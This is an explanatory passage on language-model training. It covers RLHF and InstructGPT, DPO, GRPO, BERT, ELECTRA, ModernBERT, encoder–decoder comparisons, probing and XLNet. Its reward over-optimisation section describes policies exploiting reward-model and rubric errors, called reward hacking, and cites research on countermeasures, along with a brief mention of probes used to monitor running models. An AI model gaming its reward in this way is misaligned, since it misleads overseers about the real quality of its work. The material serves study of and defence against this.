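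### From summaries to InstructGPT

OpenAI's next study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), changed the labelling more than the algorithm. The researchers collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to control, and gave labellers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions. Labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more than researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019 because they are for choices between two summaries, where random guessing would give 50 per cent agreement.

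With two replies, the reward model's loss simplifies to −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected replies and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the two-option form of softmax. If one reply scores one point higher than the other, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73 per cent of the time.

The policies were GPT-3-style decoders, which Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned on human-written summaries. After training with about 65,000 comparisons, the 1.3-billion-parameter model produced summaries that labellers preferred to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. The rate was 43 per cent for a model ten times larger trained without human feedback. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered the preference rate by only about 5 percentage points. The method required thousands of hours of labelling and, for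 the 6.7-billion-parameter model, about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to the requests that customers typed into OpenAI's service. They state that they follow the two earlier studies, so the line of descent from GPT-2 to InstructGPT, the resulting family of models, is documented. The training had three steps:

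1. About 40 contractors wrote good replies, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them by ordinary next-token training on about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, which trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters. (A version with 175 billion was sometimes unstable.)
3. PPO trained the model from step 1 on another 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty that kept it close to that model.

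Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, such as SQuAD. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in updates that trained it to predict ordinary pre-training text. The original GPT's fine-tuning had similarly kept next-token prediction as part of its training objective.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 was prompted with worked examples. They also preferred InstructGPT nearly four times out of five to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on many existing tasks phrased as instructions (instruction tuning). On tasks that required answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

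The safety gains were smaller. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. One likely reason is that labellers were told to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, even for potentially harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues left for future work the question of when a model should refuse a request. The same method can teach a model to refuse if labellers prefer refusals, since it trains the model on whatever preferences they express. The comparisons can also come from a model instead of people. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, has a model criticise and revise its own replies according to written principles and uses the results for training.

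### Direct preference optimisation

PPO is difficult to run because it uses the policy, the original model and the reward model at the same time, usually with a fourth network that predicts the expected reward, and the policy must keep generating new replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

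The method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is a problem, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply. However, the probability that people prefer one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores, and Z(x) is the same for both replies to a prompt. It therefore cancels. Replacing π\* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

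loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / ρ(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / ρ(y_l | x)])

At the start, the policy and the original model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If the policy then doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, with β = 0.1, the difference becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.626. The log-ratio of the two models replaces the reward model, so the policy can be trained by ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of comparisons. DPO relies on whole-reply probabilities even more directly than PPO does, since they are the only quantities in its loss.

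Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that it did as well as PPO or better. Those models are small by later standards, but the method spread. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative to RLHF for models with downloadable weights.

### Rewards in 2025 and 2026

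Reinforcement learning has also become simpler. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and its variants as a standard part of training after pre-training. In GRPO, the policy writes several replies to the same prompt, and each reply's reward is compared with the group's average, so no network is needed to predict the expected reward. If four replies earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first two become more likely and the others less likely.

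The reward no longer has to come from a model of human preferences. For R1, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, programs checked whether answers to mathematics and coding problems were correct and in the right format. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), R1's GRPO training kept a KL penalty against a reference model, much as in 2019. A language model can also grade replies against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Preference reward models are still useful for open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer.

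Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much larger this stage of training has become. Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks of reinforcement learning. That is at least fifty times the number of replies GPT-2 wrote at this stage in 2019. Beam's test results kept improving as the company used more computing power for this training. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones.

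### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that optimises its score too far can exploit its errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers with weaker and weaker KL penalties and had people judge the results. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. One of its known faults was a bias towards longer summaries. When a human edit had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76 per cent of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time.

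Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without paying for human labels at every step. They treated one reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true judge, the "gold" model, and used its choices to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Besides reinforcement learning, they tried best-of-n, which writes n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

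- best-of-n: d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and is back to its starting level at d = a/b. Any further optimisation leaves the model worse than before. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline, whereas with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

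In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty acted like stopping the training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

DPO also suffers from overoptimization, even though it does not use a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judged quality. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

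The amount of preference data should help determine when to stop optimising. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the achievable improvement that is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, so K should grow only with the logarithm of M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range in their experiments, would raise the limit by only about 40 per cent. The formula fitted their results closely, although a plain logarithm did about equally well for the smallest proxies. They also used a large reward model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing replies without training a policy, so the exact numbers may not apply to a full training run.

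Other remedies aim to improve the reward itself. One is to average the scores of several reward models, so that a reply cannot succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that this works better when the models were pre-trained separately than when they differ only in fine-tuning, though averaging cannot remove errors that all the models share. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) attributes part of the problem to GRPO, which gives reliable and unreliable scores the same weight within a group. The paper's remedy, a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty, reduced exploitation on three preference datasets.

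Rubrics have similar weaknesses, because a policy can learn to meet every criterion while its replies get worse overall. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes one countermeasure, dropping a random subset of the criteria at each training step, and proposes another, repairing defects in the rubric before training.

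## BERT: filling in hidden tokens from both sides

Search engines and spam filters evaluate text that someone has already written. An encoder suits this task because it can attend to the text on both sides of each token. An encoder cannot learn by next-token prediction, so Devlin and colleagues removed some tokens from BERT's input and trained it to restore them. The idea comes from the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise that Wilson Taylor described in 1953.

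### Masked-token prediction

For each training sequence, the program chooses 15 per cent of the tokens at random. It then treats the chosen tokens in one of three ways:

- 80 per cent become a placeholder, the MASK token.
- 10 per cent become a random token from the vocabulary.
- 10 per cent stay as they are.

In a full sequence of 512 tokens, the program chooses about 77. It masks about 61 of them, swaps 8 for random tokens and leaves 8 alone. BERT gives a probability distribution over its vocabulary at each chosen position, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy, added up over those positions only:

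loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the chosen positions i

Here xᵢ is the original token and x̃ is the altered text. The other 85 per cent of tokens supply context but add nothing to the loss.

Suppose the program hides "bank" in "The bank raised its rates." A decoder would have to predict the word from "The" alone. The table, again with invented probabilities, shows how the prediction changes as more of the words to its right become visible.

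| Visible text | bank | hotel | dog | Loss for "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The … | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 6.2 |
| The … raised its | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 4.6 |
| The … raised its rates. | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 1.2 |

A dog can raise its head, so "raised its" doesn't help much. "Rates" rules out the dog and leaves businesses that charge for something.

BERT's training uses the 80/10/10 rule because MASK never appears in the text that people later give the model. If BERT predicted words only at MASK tokens, it could fail to learn useful vectors for ordinary words. Under the rule, any word might be a random replacement or one that BERT has to predict, so the model needs a context-based vector for every token. The unchanged tokens also bias each vector towards the actual word. The random replacements affect only 1.5 per cent of all tokens, which Devlin and colleagues considered too few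 to do harm.

Tests in the BERT paper suggest that the mixed masking rule matters little if the model is then fine-tuned. Using MASK every time gave 84.3 per cent accuracy on MultiNLI, the large entailment dataset, compared with 84.2 for the mixed rule. The rule helped more when BERT's weights stayed frozen and a separate network used its vectors to find names in text. The F1 score was then 94.9 with the mixed rule and 94.0 with MASK alone. Fine-tuning apparently lets the model adjust to text without MASK tokens, which a frozen model cannot do.

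### Next-sentence prediction and the CLS token

BERT was trained on a second task at the same time, next-sentence prediction. Each input contains two stretches of text with a separator token between them. Half the time the second stretch follows the first in the training text, and half the time it comes from a random place in that text. After "The bank raised its rates", BERT might get "Mortgages became more expensive" or "The recipe needs two eggs", and it has to predict whether the second stretch follows the first. It was right 97 to 98 per cent of the time.

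To give one answer about the whole input, BERT adds a token at the start called CLS (for "classification"), which does not stand for any word. Because CLS can attend to every position, its final vector, C, can contain information from the entire text. For a new task, developers add an output layer on top of C and fine-tune the whole model. GPT is fine-tuned in much the same way, but its output layer uses the vector of the last token. Devlin and colleagues warn that before fine-tuning, C is not a meaningful summary of the text. Encoders that screen prompts for harmful content typically have this kind of output layer.

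To find the answer to a question in a SQuAD passage, BERT scores every token as a possible start and end of the answer. Fine-tuning adds two vectors, S and E, for this purpose. A token's start score is the dot product of its vector with S, and its end score is the dot product with E. BERT returns the span with the highest sum of start and end scores.

### Results and the left-to-right comparison

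The larger BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, compared with 72.8 for GPT. Its accuracy on MultiNLI was 86.7 per cent, 4.6 points above the previous best. On SQuAD v1.1, a combination of seven BERT models that had also trained on another question-answering dataset reached an F1 of 93.2, higher than the human score of 91.2. A single model with the same extra training scored 91.8. On SQuAD v2.0, where some questions have no answer in the passage, BERT scored 83.1, below the human score of 89.5.

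BERT also had more training text than GPT, and the version with these scores was about three times GPT's size. To find out how much the two-sided training contributed, Devlin and colleagues retrained the smaller BERT on the same data, first without next-sentence prediction, and then as a left-to-right model that also lacked it.

| Model | MultiNLI (entailment) | QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | MRPC (paraphrase) | SST-2 (sentiment) | SQuAD v1.1 (F1) |
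|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Without next-sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left to right, without next-sentence prediction | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison. Left-to-right training lowered the score by about 10 points on SQuAD and 9 on MRPC, but only half a point on sentiment, which a reader can often judge from a few words. The SQuAD drop makes sense because a left-to-right model has to score each token as the start of an answer without seeing what follows. Devlin and colleagues tried to improve the left-to-right model by adding a two-directional recurrent network on top during fine-tuning. This raised its SQuAD score to 84.9, still 3 points short, and slightly lowered its scores on three of the other four tasks. Attending to both sides in every layer therefore worked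 better than combining them at the end.

### The costs of masking

When BERT fills two gaps, it predicts each word independently of the other. Suppose the only possible sentences are "The bank raised its rates" and "The dog raised its paw", each equally likely, and the program hides both nouns. A perfect BERT gives "bank" and "dog" a probability of ½ each in the first gap, and "rates" and "paw" ½ each in the second. Each prediction is correct, but drawing the two words separately produces "The dog raised its rates" a quarter of the time and "The bank raised its paw" another quarter, so half the sentences are nonsense.

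This is one reason BERT has no simple way to generate text. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) points out that its predictions for different positions need not be consistent with a single probability distribution over texts. In 2019, Wang and Cho proposed a workaround that starts with a text and repeatedly masks one token and refills it. Later researchers found a fault in their mathematical justification, although it is still possible to reconstruct a distribution over whole texts from BERT's predictions. The procedure also has to process the text again for every token it replaces.

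Training is also inefficient, because BERT learns directly from only 15 per cent of the tokens it processes. Devlin and colleagues found that BERT improved slightly more slowly than a left-to-right model but became more accurate almost immediately.

### ELECTRA and DeBERTa

*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fill-in-the-blank exercise with one that uses every token. A small masked-token model, the generator, fills the gaps with plausible words. The main encoder then labels each token as original or replaced. If the generator turns the example into "The bank raised its prices.", the encoder should mark "prices" as replaced and the other five tokens as original. The encoder never receives a MASK token, and developers discard the generator after training. The generator worked best at a quarter to half the encoder's size, perhaps because a stronger one makes the task too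 hard.

Clark and colleagues then built intermediate versions to find out which change mattered.

| Training task | GLUE |
|---|---|
| BERT's task | 82.2 |
| Same, but with the generator's words in place of MASK | 82.4 |
| Same, but predicting every token | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA | 85.0 |
| ELECTRA, with a loss on only 15 per cent of tokens | 82.4 |

These scores come from GLUE's development set, so they are not comparable with the 80.5 above. Removing MASK gained only 0.2 points, although BERT's 80/10/10 rule had already dealt with part of that problem. Learning from every token accounted for most of the improvement and also reduced the computation needed for training. An ELECTRA with 14 million parameters, trained for four days on one graphics processor, scored 79.9, while GPT scored 78.8 with about thirty times the computation.

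*DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) instead changed how attention is calculated. BERT adds a token's position vector to its content vector before the first layer. DeBERTa keeps the two separate and calculates attention scores from both the contents of two tokens and the distance between them. The words "deep" and "learning", for example, are much more closely related when side by side than when in different sentences. A DeBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, just above humans (89.8) and the largest T5 (89.3). *DeBERTaV3* (2021) combined this design with ELECTRA's training task, which raised accuracy on MultiNLI by 2.5 points and F1 on SQuAD v2.0 by 3.8.

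DeBERTaV3 did much worse than BERT at search, where a system converts the query and documents into vectors and looks for the closest match. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) trained several encoders for search in the same way. DeBERTaV3 scored 20.2 on BEIR, a collection of search tests, while BERT scored 38.9, even though DeBERTaV3 was well ahead on GLUE. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to ELECTRA's training task, which only requires the model to decide whether each token is original, so the last layer can discard information about which word it was. They note that DeBERTa models trained to fill in masked tokens do not have the problem, contrary to earlier researchers' view that DeBERTa's architecture was to blame. They kept ELECTRA's task and added a second one, reconstructing each token from the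 vectors of two tokens on either side of it. Their 31-million-parameter model scored 86.0 on GLUE, compared with 83.5 for a similar-sized encoder trained on masked tokens, and the two did about equally well on a broad test of text vectors.

### ModernBERT

While decoders grew rapidly, many search and classification systems continued to use the original BERT. Warner and colleagues updated it with techniques from newer decoders to create ModernBERT. It trained on 2 trillion tokens, whereas BERT had processed about 128 billion, counting repeats. It can read 8,192 tokens at once instead of 512. To limit the computation this requires, two layers out of three let a token attend only within a window of 128 tokens. They masked 30 per cent of the tokens, because later research had found BERT's 15 per cent too low. They also dropped next-sentence prediction, which they say adds computation without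 improving performance. BERT's own ablation had found a benefit, but later studies did not, including the one that introduced RoBERTa, an improved BERT from 2019.

The smaller ModernBERT scored 88.4 on GLUE, compared with 84.7 for BERT and 88.1 for DeBERTaV3. It scored 41.6 on the BEIR search tests. On 512-token texts, it ran twice as fast as DeBERTaV3 but somewhat slower than BERT. Part of ModernBERT's advantage may come from its training data. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) compared a French ModernBERT with an existing French model that used DeBERTaV3's design, both trained on the same text. The DeBERTaV3 design learned more from the same amount of data and did better overall, but ModernBERT was faster.

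Warner and colleagues list detecting toxic prompts among the uses of encoders. They also consider ModernBERT much less likely than a generative model to produce harmful content, because it can fill gaps but cannot write longer text.

Researchers are still developing encoders. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) introduces a Turkish encoder and calls ModernBERT's architecture the de facto basis for language-specific models. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) uses that architecture for Icelandic models with up to 1 billion parameters.

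### Ettin's paired encoders and decoders

Most comparisons of encoders and decoders involve models that also differ in size, data or training method. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, removed these differences by training matched pairs of models called Ettin. Each pair has one encoder and one decoder with the same number of layers and weights, trained on the same public data with almost the same settings. The two differ in their attention mask and training task. The pairs come in six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. All were trained on about 2 trillion tokens except the largest pair, which was trained on a third as many because the researchers ran out of computing time.

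The table gives accuracy on MultiNLI, a score for finding relevant passages, and an average over ten tests designed for generative models.

| Parameters | Model | MultiNLI | Search | Generative tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | Encoder | 79.5 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| | Decoder | 77.6 | 29.1 | 36.4 |
| 150 million | Encoder | 89.2 | 40.0 | 42.9 |
| | Decoder | 85.6 | 37.7 | 46.2 |
| 400 million | Encoder | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
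| | Decoder | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| 1 billion | Encoder | 91.8 | 43.4 | 50.7 |
| | Decoder | 89.9 | 41.7 | 59.0 |

The encoder was better at classification and search at every size. On MultiNLI, a classification test, the encoder with 150 million parameters beat the decoder with 400 million, so two-sided training helped more there than making the decoder over twice as large. The decoder was better on the generative tests, and its lead grew from about 1 point to 8 as the models got larger. The encoders generated text by repeatedly filling in the first of three MASK tokens placed at the end of the text. They did well on generative tests that resembled classification. At 400 million parameters, the encoder beat the decoder by 35.6 to 33.6 on ARC, a set of science questions, but it answered only 6.4 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 18.3 per cent for the decoder.

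Ettin measures the combined effect of the mask and the training task, and only in small models. Weller and colleagues suspect that a 3-billion-parameter encoder would beat the decoders with 7 billion or more parameters that lead the search and classification rankings, but no encoder that large existed for them to test.

Since most large models are decoders, developers often turn one into an encoder by removing the causal mask and training it further on hidden tokens. Weller and colleagues tried this with 50 billion tokens. The converted 400-million-parameter decoder scored 41.4 in search, close to the encoder's 42.2, but its MultiNLI score fell slightly, to 87.6. Turning an encoder into a decoder also fell short. After next-token training, the 1-billion-parameter encoder scored 52.2 on the generative tests, compared with 59.0 for the original decoder.

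In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about conversion. They trained 38 models and found that, for a fixed amount of computation, next-token training followed by masked-token training produced better encoders than masked-token training alone. Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of data. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained on only about 100 billion tokens, and next-token prediction has an early advantage because the model learns from every token. Another difference is that the masked stage in their longest conversion was about half as long as the original training, compared with a fortieth in Ettin. The mixed approach has since spread. MoganBert-TR used it from the start, and *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*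 (2026) applied a period of next-token training to existing ModernBERT models.

The matched pairs also differed in gender bias. When Weller and colleagues had the models choose pronouns for people in various occupations, encoders and decoders both favoured male pronouns, but encoders chose gender-neutral ones much more often. Each pair was trained on the same data, so the training method must have made the difference.

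### Reading grammar and meaning from the layers

BERT's success led researchers to ask what its vectors contain. They studied this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors while the model stays frozen. A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where h is a token's vector at some layer, and A and b are the probe's learned parameters. If the probe can identify the verbs in new sentences, that layer's vectors contain information that separates verbs from other words.

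Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used probes to locate different kinds of information in BERT's layers. The information appeared in the same order as the processing steps in older language software: parts of speech (such as "raised" being a verb), sentence structure, names, who did what to whom, and finally coreference (such as "its" referring to the bank). This order holds on average, but in individual sentences BERT can depart from it and use later layers to revise an earlier interpretation.

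A probe is a trained model, so its success may reflect what it learned from its own training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They randomly gave every distinct word one of 45 labels, so that "bank" might always have label 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict them. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. They ran the test on ELMo, the recurrent model that preceded GPT.

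| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost anything. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer scores higher because it makes each word easier to recognise, which can help a probe memorise labels.

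*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A vector that identifies the word "bank" contains everything needed to look up the word's label. A high control score may therefore partly reflect how clearly the vectors identify words. Control tasks also don't test whether a model uses the information it contains.

Probing is now common on decoders, and some safety researchers use probes to monitor models as they run. Researchers also use Hewitt and Liang's check on decoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, recommends it as a baseline. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success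 when the researchers transplant them. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes in the main results beat their controls.

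## XLNet: predicting tokens in shuffled order

BERT can use the text on both sides of a masked token, but it predicts each masked token independently of the others and trains on a MASK token that ordinary text never contains. Yang and colleagues designed XLNet to fix both problems while keeping the two-sided context.

They illustrate the independence problem with "New York is a city", where the model has to predict the first two words. BERT's training maximises

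log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | is a city)

If XLNet predicts "New" before "York", its training maximises

log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | New, is a city)

When "New" and "York" are both hidden, BERT predicts them separately. If the city could equally be Los Angeles, those predictions could combine into "New Angeles". XLNet avoids this because "New" is already visible when it predicts "York". BERT can still learn the connection between the two words, because its program hides tokens at random and leaves "New" visible about 85 per cent of the time when "York" is a target.

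Yang and colleagues object that BERT sees the MASK token during training but not in later use. BERT's training leaves some of the chosen tokens unchanged, but they argue that it can do this for only a few, because a model that usually had the answer in its input could copy it. The ELECTRA experiments later suggested that this mismatch does little harm.

A left-to-right model such as GPT has neither fault, but it cannot use later words.

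### The permutation objective

There are n! orders in which to predict n tokens, or 720 for the six tokens of "The bank raised its rates." The product rule for probabilities holds in every one of them. XLNet's training program draws an order z at random for each text, and the objective is the average over all orders:

maximise E_z [ Σₜ log p(x_z(t) | x_z(1), …, x_z(t−1)) ]

Here z(t) is the position that comes t-th in the order. The model uses the same weights for every order, so over many texts it learns to predict a token from any mixture of words to its left and right. Yang and colleagues borrowed the idea from orderless NADE, an earlier neural network for estimating probabilities.

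XLNet shuffles only the order in which it predicts tokens. Each token keeps its original positional encoding, and an attention mask controls which tokens the model can use for each prediction. Shuffling the text itself would train the model on scrambled sentences, even though it would later be used on normal ones.

The table follows one order, with invented probabilities.

| Step | Visible text | Position to predict | Token | Probability | Loss |
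|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `_ _ _ _ _ _` | 5 | rates | 0.0002 | 8.5 |
| 2 | `_ _ _ _ rates _` | 3 | raised | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| 3 | `_ _ raised _ rates _` | 6 | . | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | `_ _ raised _ rates .` | 1 | The | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | `The _ raised _ rates .` | 4 | its | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | `The _ raised its rates .` | 2 | bank | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The losses add up to 17.5, as they did when GPT predicted the sentence from left to right. With perfect probabilities, every order gives the same total, though a real model's totals can differ. The order changes how the loss is divided among the tokens. The loss on "Bank" was 6.2 when only "The" was visible and is 1.2 here, while the loss on "rates" is now very high because it is predicted first.

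### Two streams of attention

An ordinary Transformer fails at this task because it has no way to represent which position it is predicting. GPT doesn't need to represent this because it always uses the latest token's vector to predict the token immediately after it. In a shuffled order, the next target could be anywhere. After "rates" and "raised", the order above continues with position 6, but another order might continue with position 2. The visible tokens are the same in both cases, so an ordinary Transformer would give the same probabilities for both positions, even though a full stop is likely at the end of the sentence and very unlikely as its second token.

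The model therefore needs a vector that contains the target's position but not the target word, which would give away the answer. Later steps, however, need that word as context. One vector cannot meet both requirements, so XLNet computes two for each position:

- The **content vector** draws on the token itself and the tokens that precede it in the order.
- The **query vector** draws on the position and the preceding tokens, but not on the token itself.

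The grids show both attention masks for the order in the table. The columns are the six tokens in their normal order, and an x marks a token that the row's vector can attend to.

```
            Content stream     Query stream
The         x . x . x x        . . x . x x
bank        x x x x x x        x . x x x x
raised      . . x . x .        . . . . x .
its         x . x x x x        x . x . x x
rates       . . . . x .        . . . . . .
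full stop   . . x . x x        . . x . x .
```

The query grid is the content grid without its diagonal. "Bank" comes last in the order, so its query vector can use every other word, while "rates" comes first and its query vector can use none. Both streams use the same weights and compute their keys and values from the content vectors. All query vectors start identical, and the attention scores supply the position because they depend on the distance between two places in the text. XLNet makes its predictions from the query vectors in the last layer. For fine-tuning, developers discard the query stream, and the content stream works like an ordinary Transformer.

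### Why XLNet predicts only the last tokens

The first few predictions in an order are little better than guesses, as the loss for "rates" suggests. In early experiments, the model learned slowly when it had to predict every token, so Yang and colleagues trained it to predict only about the last sixth of each order, where most of the text is already visible. A sequence of 512 tokens then has about 85 targets, close to the 77 or so in BERT. In the six-token example, the only target is "bank", which XLNet predicts from all the other words, much as BERT would if "bank" were masked.

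In practice, XLNet's task is closer to BERT's than the formula suggests. The main difference is that XLNet can use one target to help predict another. To take advantage of this, Yang and colleagues chose targets in runs of up to five neighbouring tokens, so words such as "New" and "York" were more likely to be targets together.

XLNet also took two features from Transformer-XL, an earlier left-to-right model. It uses the distances between tokens when computing attention scores, and it keeps a memory of the previous stretch of text. Either feature could improve a model whatever its training task, which complicates the comparison with BERT.

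### RoBERTa and what remained of the gain

The larger XLNet, trained on the same text as BERT with nearly the same settings, beat the best of three BERT versions on all eleven datasets that Yang and colleagues tried. It scored an F1 of 87.8 on SQuAD v2.0, against BERT's 85.5, and its accuracy on MultiNLI was 88.4 per cent, against 87.3. Yang and colleagues then trained XLNet on about ten times as much text.

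Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), at Facebook and the University of Washington, replied a month later in *RoBERTa* that BERT's developers had not trained it enough. They kept BERT's design and masked-token prediction but dropped next-sentence prediction, used bigger batches and longer sequences, and trained for longer on more text. They also drew a new mask each time a text came up, whereas BERT's developers had prepared ten masked copies of each text in advance and trained on each copy four times.

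The table compares the larger models. The number of sequences is the number of training updates multiplied by the batch size.

| Model | Text | Sequences processed | SQuAD v2.0 (F1) | MultiNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original version | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| XLNet | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 87.8 | 88.4 | 94.4 |
| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
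| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| XLNet, first full version | 126 GB | 1 billion | 88.8 | 89.8 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 4 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |
| XLNet, retrained | 158 GB | 4 billion | 90.6 | 90.8 | 97.0 |

(The 13 GB and 16 GB are the same two collections, probably cleaned in slightly different ways.)

The longest-trained RoBERTa beat the first full XLNet on all three tests, and on the public GLUE leaderboard it scored 88.5 to XLNet's 88.4. Masked-token prediction could therefore match XLNet, but this RoBERTa had processed four times as many sequences as XLNet. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that other methods might also improve with more tuning. XLNet did improve when Yang and colleagues retrained it with RoBERTa's settings on a similar amount of text. It then beat RoBERTa on most tests, though RoBERTa stayed slightly ahead on the small entailment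 test RTE (86.6 against 85.9).

Experiments with smaller models, all trained on BERT's original text, come closer to isolating the effect of the shuffled order.

| Smaller model | RACE | SQuAD v2.0 (F1) | MultiNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64.3 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 92.8 |
| BERT, retrained by Liu and colleagues | 65.6 | 79.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 |
| BERT's task with Transformer-XL's design | 65.0 | 79.6 | 84.9 | 92.6 |
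| XLNet without runs of neighbouring targets | 66.0 | 80.6 | 85.5 | 93.1 |
| XLNet | 66.7 | 81.0 | 85.6 | 93.4 |

XLNet beat the original BERT by nearly 5 points on SQuAD. More than 3 of those points came with Transformer-XL's design, and Liu and colleagues gained about as much just by training BERT better. The best estimate of the permutation objective's own contribution, from comparing the third and fourth rows, is between half a point and one point on each test.

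That gain looks real but small. Yang and colleagues say the objective mostly helps the model learn more from the same text. A developer with enough text and computing power could get similar results by training a simpler model for longer. ModernBERT, for example, uses masked-token prediction.

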